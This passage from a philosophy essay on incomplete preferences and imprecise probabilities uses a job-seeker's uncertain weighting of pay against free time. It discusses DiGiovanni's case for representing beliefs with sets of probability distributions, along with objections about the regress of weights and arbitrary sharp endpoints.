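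But the range may not shrink. If her two rules are "use the lower weight" and "use the higher weight", they give 0.4 and 0.6 again, and so will any further pair of the same kind. Whether the regress is harmless therefore depends on what a person thinks at each level.

One participant had pointed out that the candidate functions don't determine their own relative weights. The same participant thought a person should get those weights from the moral reflection that gave her the candidates. This stops the regress if her reflection settles how much each candidate counts, but otherwise she still lacks the weights.

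### When no single probability is warranted

Someone who can't settle on one probability could use a set of them. DiGiovanni (2025) argues for doing this with beliefs about the world in *Should you go with your best guess?*. One example is whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A pause might give researchers time to make AI systems safer, or it might give careless developers time to catch up. After much thought, a person may find neither case stronger and still not think them equally strong.

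DiGiovanni proposes representing a person's beliefs with the set of all probability distributions that her evidence leaves open. As in Bewley's model of preference gaps that come from beliefs, she prefers one action to another only if every distribution favours it. Slightly stronger evidence for an action may therefore leave her still without a preference. If she had no idea whether a pause would help when 34,000 people had signed a letter supporting it, learning that the number had risen to 40,000 needn't change that.

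One objection is that an agent with a set of probability distributions could assign a weight to each and average them. DiGiovanni replies that the same difficulty often recurs, because the agent may have no better reason for one choice of weights than for another. Giving every possibility equal weight doesn't help unless there is one natural way to describe the possibilities. For example, suppose we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long. The probability that a cube's sides are shorter than half a metre is one half if all lengths are equally likely, but one quarter if all face areas are equally likely.

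The job-seeker faces the same problem with her values. Suppose she knows only that her weight on pay lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A point of free time is then worth between two thirds of a point and 1.5 points of pay, and the same range applies to the value of a point of pay in free time.

| What she treats as equally likely | Probability that A beats B |
|---|---|
| Every weight on pay | 0.5 |
| Every value of free time, measured in pay | 0.4 |
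| Every value of pay, measured in free time | 0.6 |

All three rows describe the same state of ignorance.

However, an arbitrary best guess about the job-seeker's weight shows only that she lacks good grounds for a precise probability, not that her values leave A and B incomparable. Someone guessing how many sweets are in a jar may say 612 and admit that 611 would have been as good a guess. The jar still contains a definite number of sweets, and either it contains more than the next jar or it doesn't. DiGiovanni's argument is about what we should believe, so it can justify a set of probabilities even when there is an exact fact to be discovered.

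Such a set can still bring back the gap in her preferences. Suppose she is certain that her weight is either 0.4 or 0.6, and let q be the probability of 0.4. If the two functions share a scale, averaging them gives the same utilities as a single function with this weight on pay:

w = 0.4q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.2q

The weight w is 0.6 when q is 0 and 0.4 when q is 1, and every weight in between corresponds to exactly one value of q. So if she allows every probability from 0 to 1, the averages are exactly the utility functions with weights from 0.4 to 0.6. These are the functions in the multi-utility representation of someone with a preference gap.

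| Comparison | Difference in expected utility | Range as q goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A-plus minus A | 0.6 − 0.2q | 0.6 to 0.4 |
| A minus B | 1.2 − 2.4q | 1.2 to −1.2 |
| A-plus minus B | 1.8 − 2.6q | 1.8 to −0.8 |

She prefers A-plus to A under every probability, but she does not rank either against B. The scale problem also disappears in this case, because multiplying one function by a positive number changes which q gives which weight but leaves the whole set of weights the same.

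She recovers some of her preferences with a narrower set of probabilities. If q lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the weight lies between 0.49 and 0.51. A-plus then ranks above B at every weight in this range, while A and B remain unranked. The scale matters again, because multiplying one function would shift the range.

Some philosophers object that using sets of probabilities permits too many actions. DiGiovanni discusses an example from Mogensen, who compares donating to a charity that distributes malaria nets with donating to one that grants wishes to sick children. Saving lives affects population growth, and through it wild animals, resources and the distant future. If we care about all these effects and can't assign them precise probabilities, the rule may permit either donation. DiGiovanni answers that we can choose between permitted actions for other reasons, such as a duty to respond to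 present suffering.

Another objection is that precise forecasts work. The best forecasters of political events do much better than chance, even on questions where we might have expected them to have no idea. DiGiovanni replies that this leaves open how precise we should be about unfamiliar questions. The objection is also harder to apply to values. We can score an election forecast once the votes are counted, but if the job-seeker's values don't settle how much weight to give pay, there is no result to score her guess against.

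### Sharp edges

A set of weights has exact limits too. Someone who thinks it arbitrary to give the job-seeker a weight of 0.5 may find a range that includes 0.4 but excludes 0.39 equally arbitrary. In the chain of jobs with free time of 3, the model ranks a job with pay of 9.5 above B but leaves one with pay of 9.49 unranked against B. The job-seeker is unlikely to notice such a change in her attitudes.

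DiGiovanni concedes that a set replaces one apparently arbitrary number with two, and that the limits of our beliefs are probably vague. Broome's account has a similar problem, since "this job is better than B" must stop being true at some exact point in the chain. He finds this hard to believe, but recommends soft indeterminacy as the less bad of two options. Hill adds further sets to represent degrees of confidence, but each new set has its own exact limits.

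But errors in the endpoints of the range affect only some comparisons. If the range should have been 0.39 to 0.61, the model gives the wrong answer for jobs in the chain with pay from 9.5 to about 9.8 and from about 5.2 to 5.3. It is still right to leave the jobs between those bands unranked against B. A single weight of 0.5 ranks all of those jobs except the one with pay of 7, which it makes equal to B.

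The exact limits 0.4 and 0.6 belong to the model, and using them doesn't commit us to saying that the job-seeker has an exact weight or a complete ranking. Her ranking remains incomplete even if we list exactly which pairs of jobs she doesn't rank.
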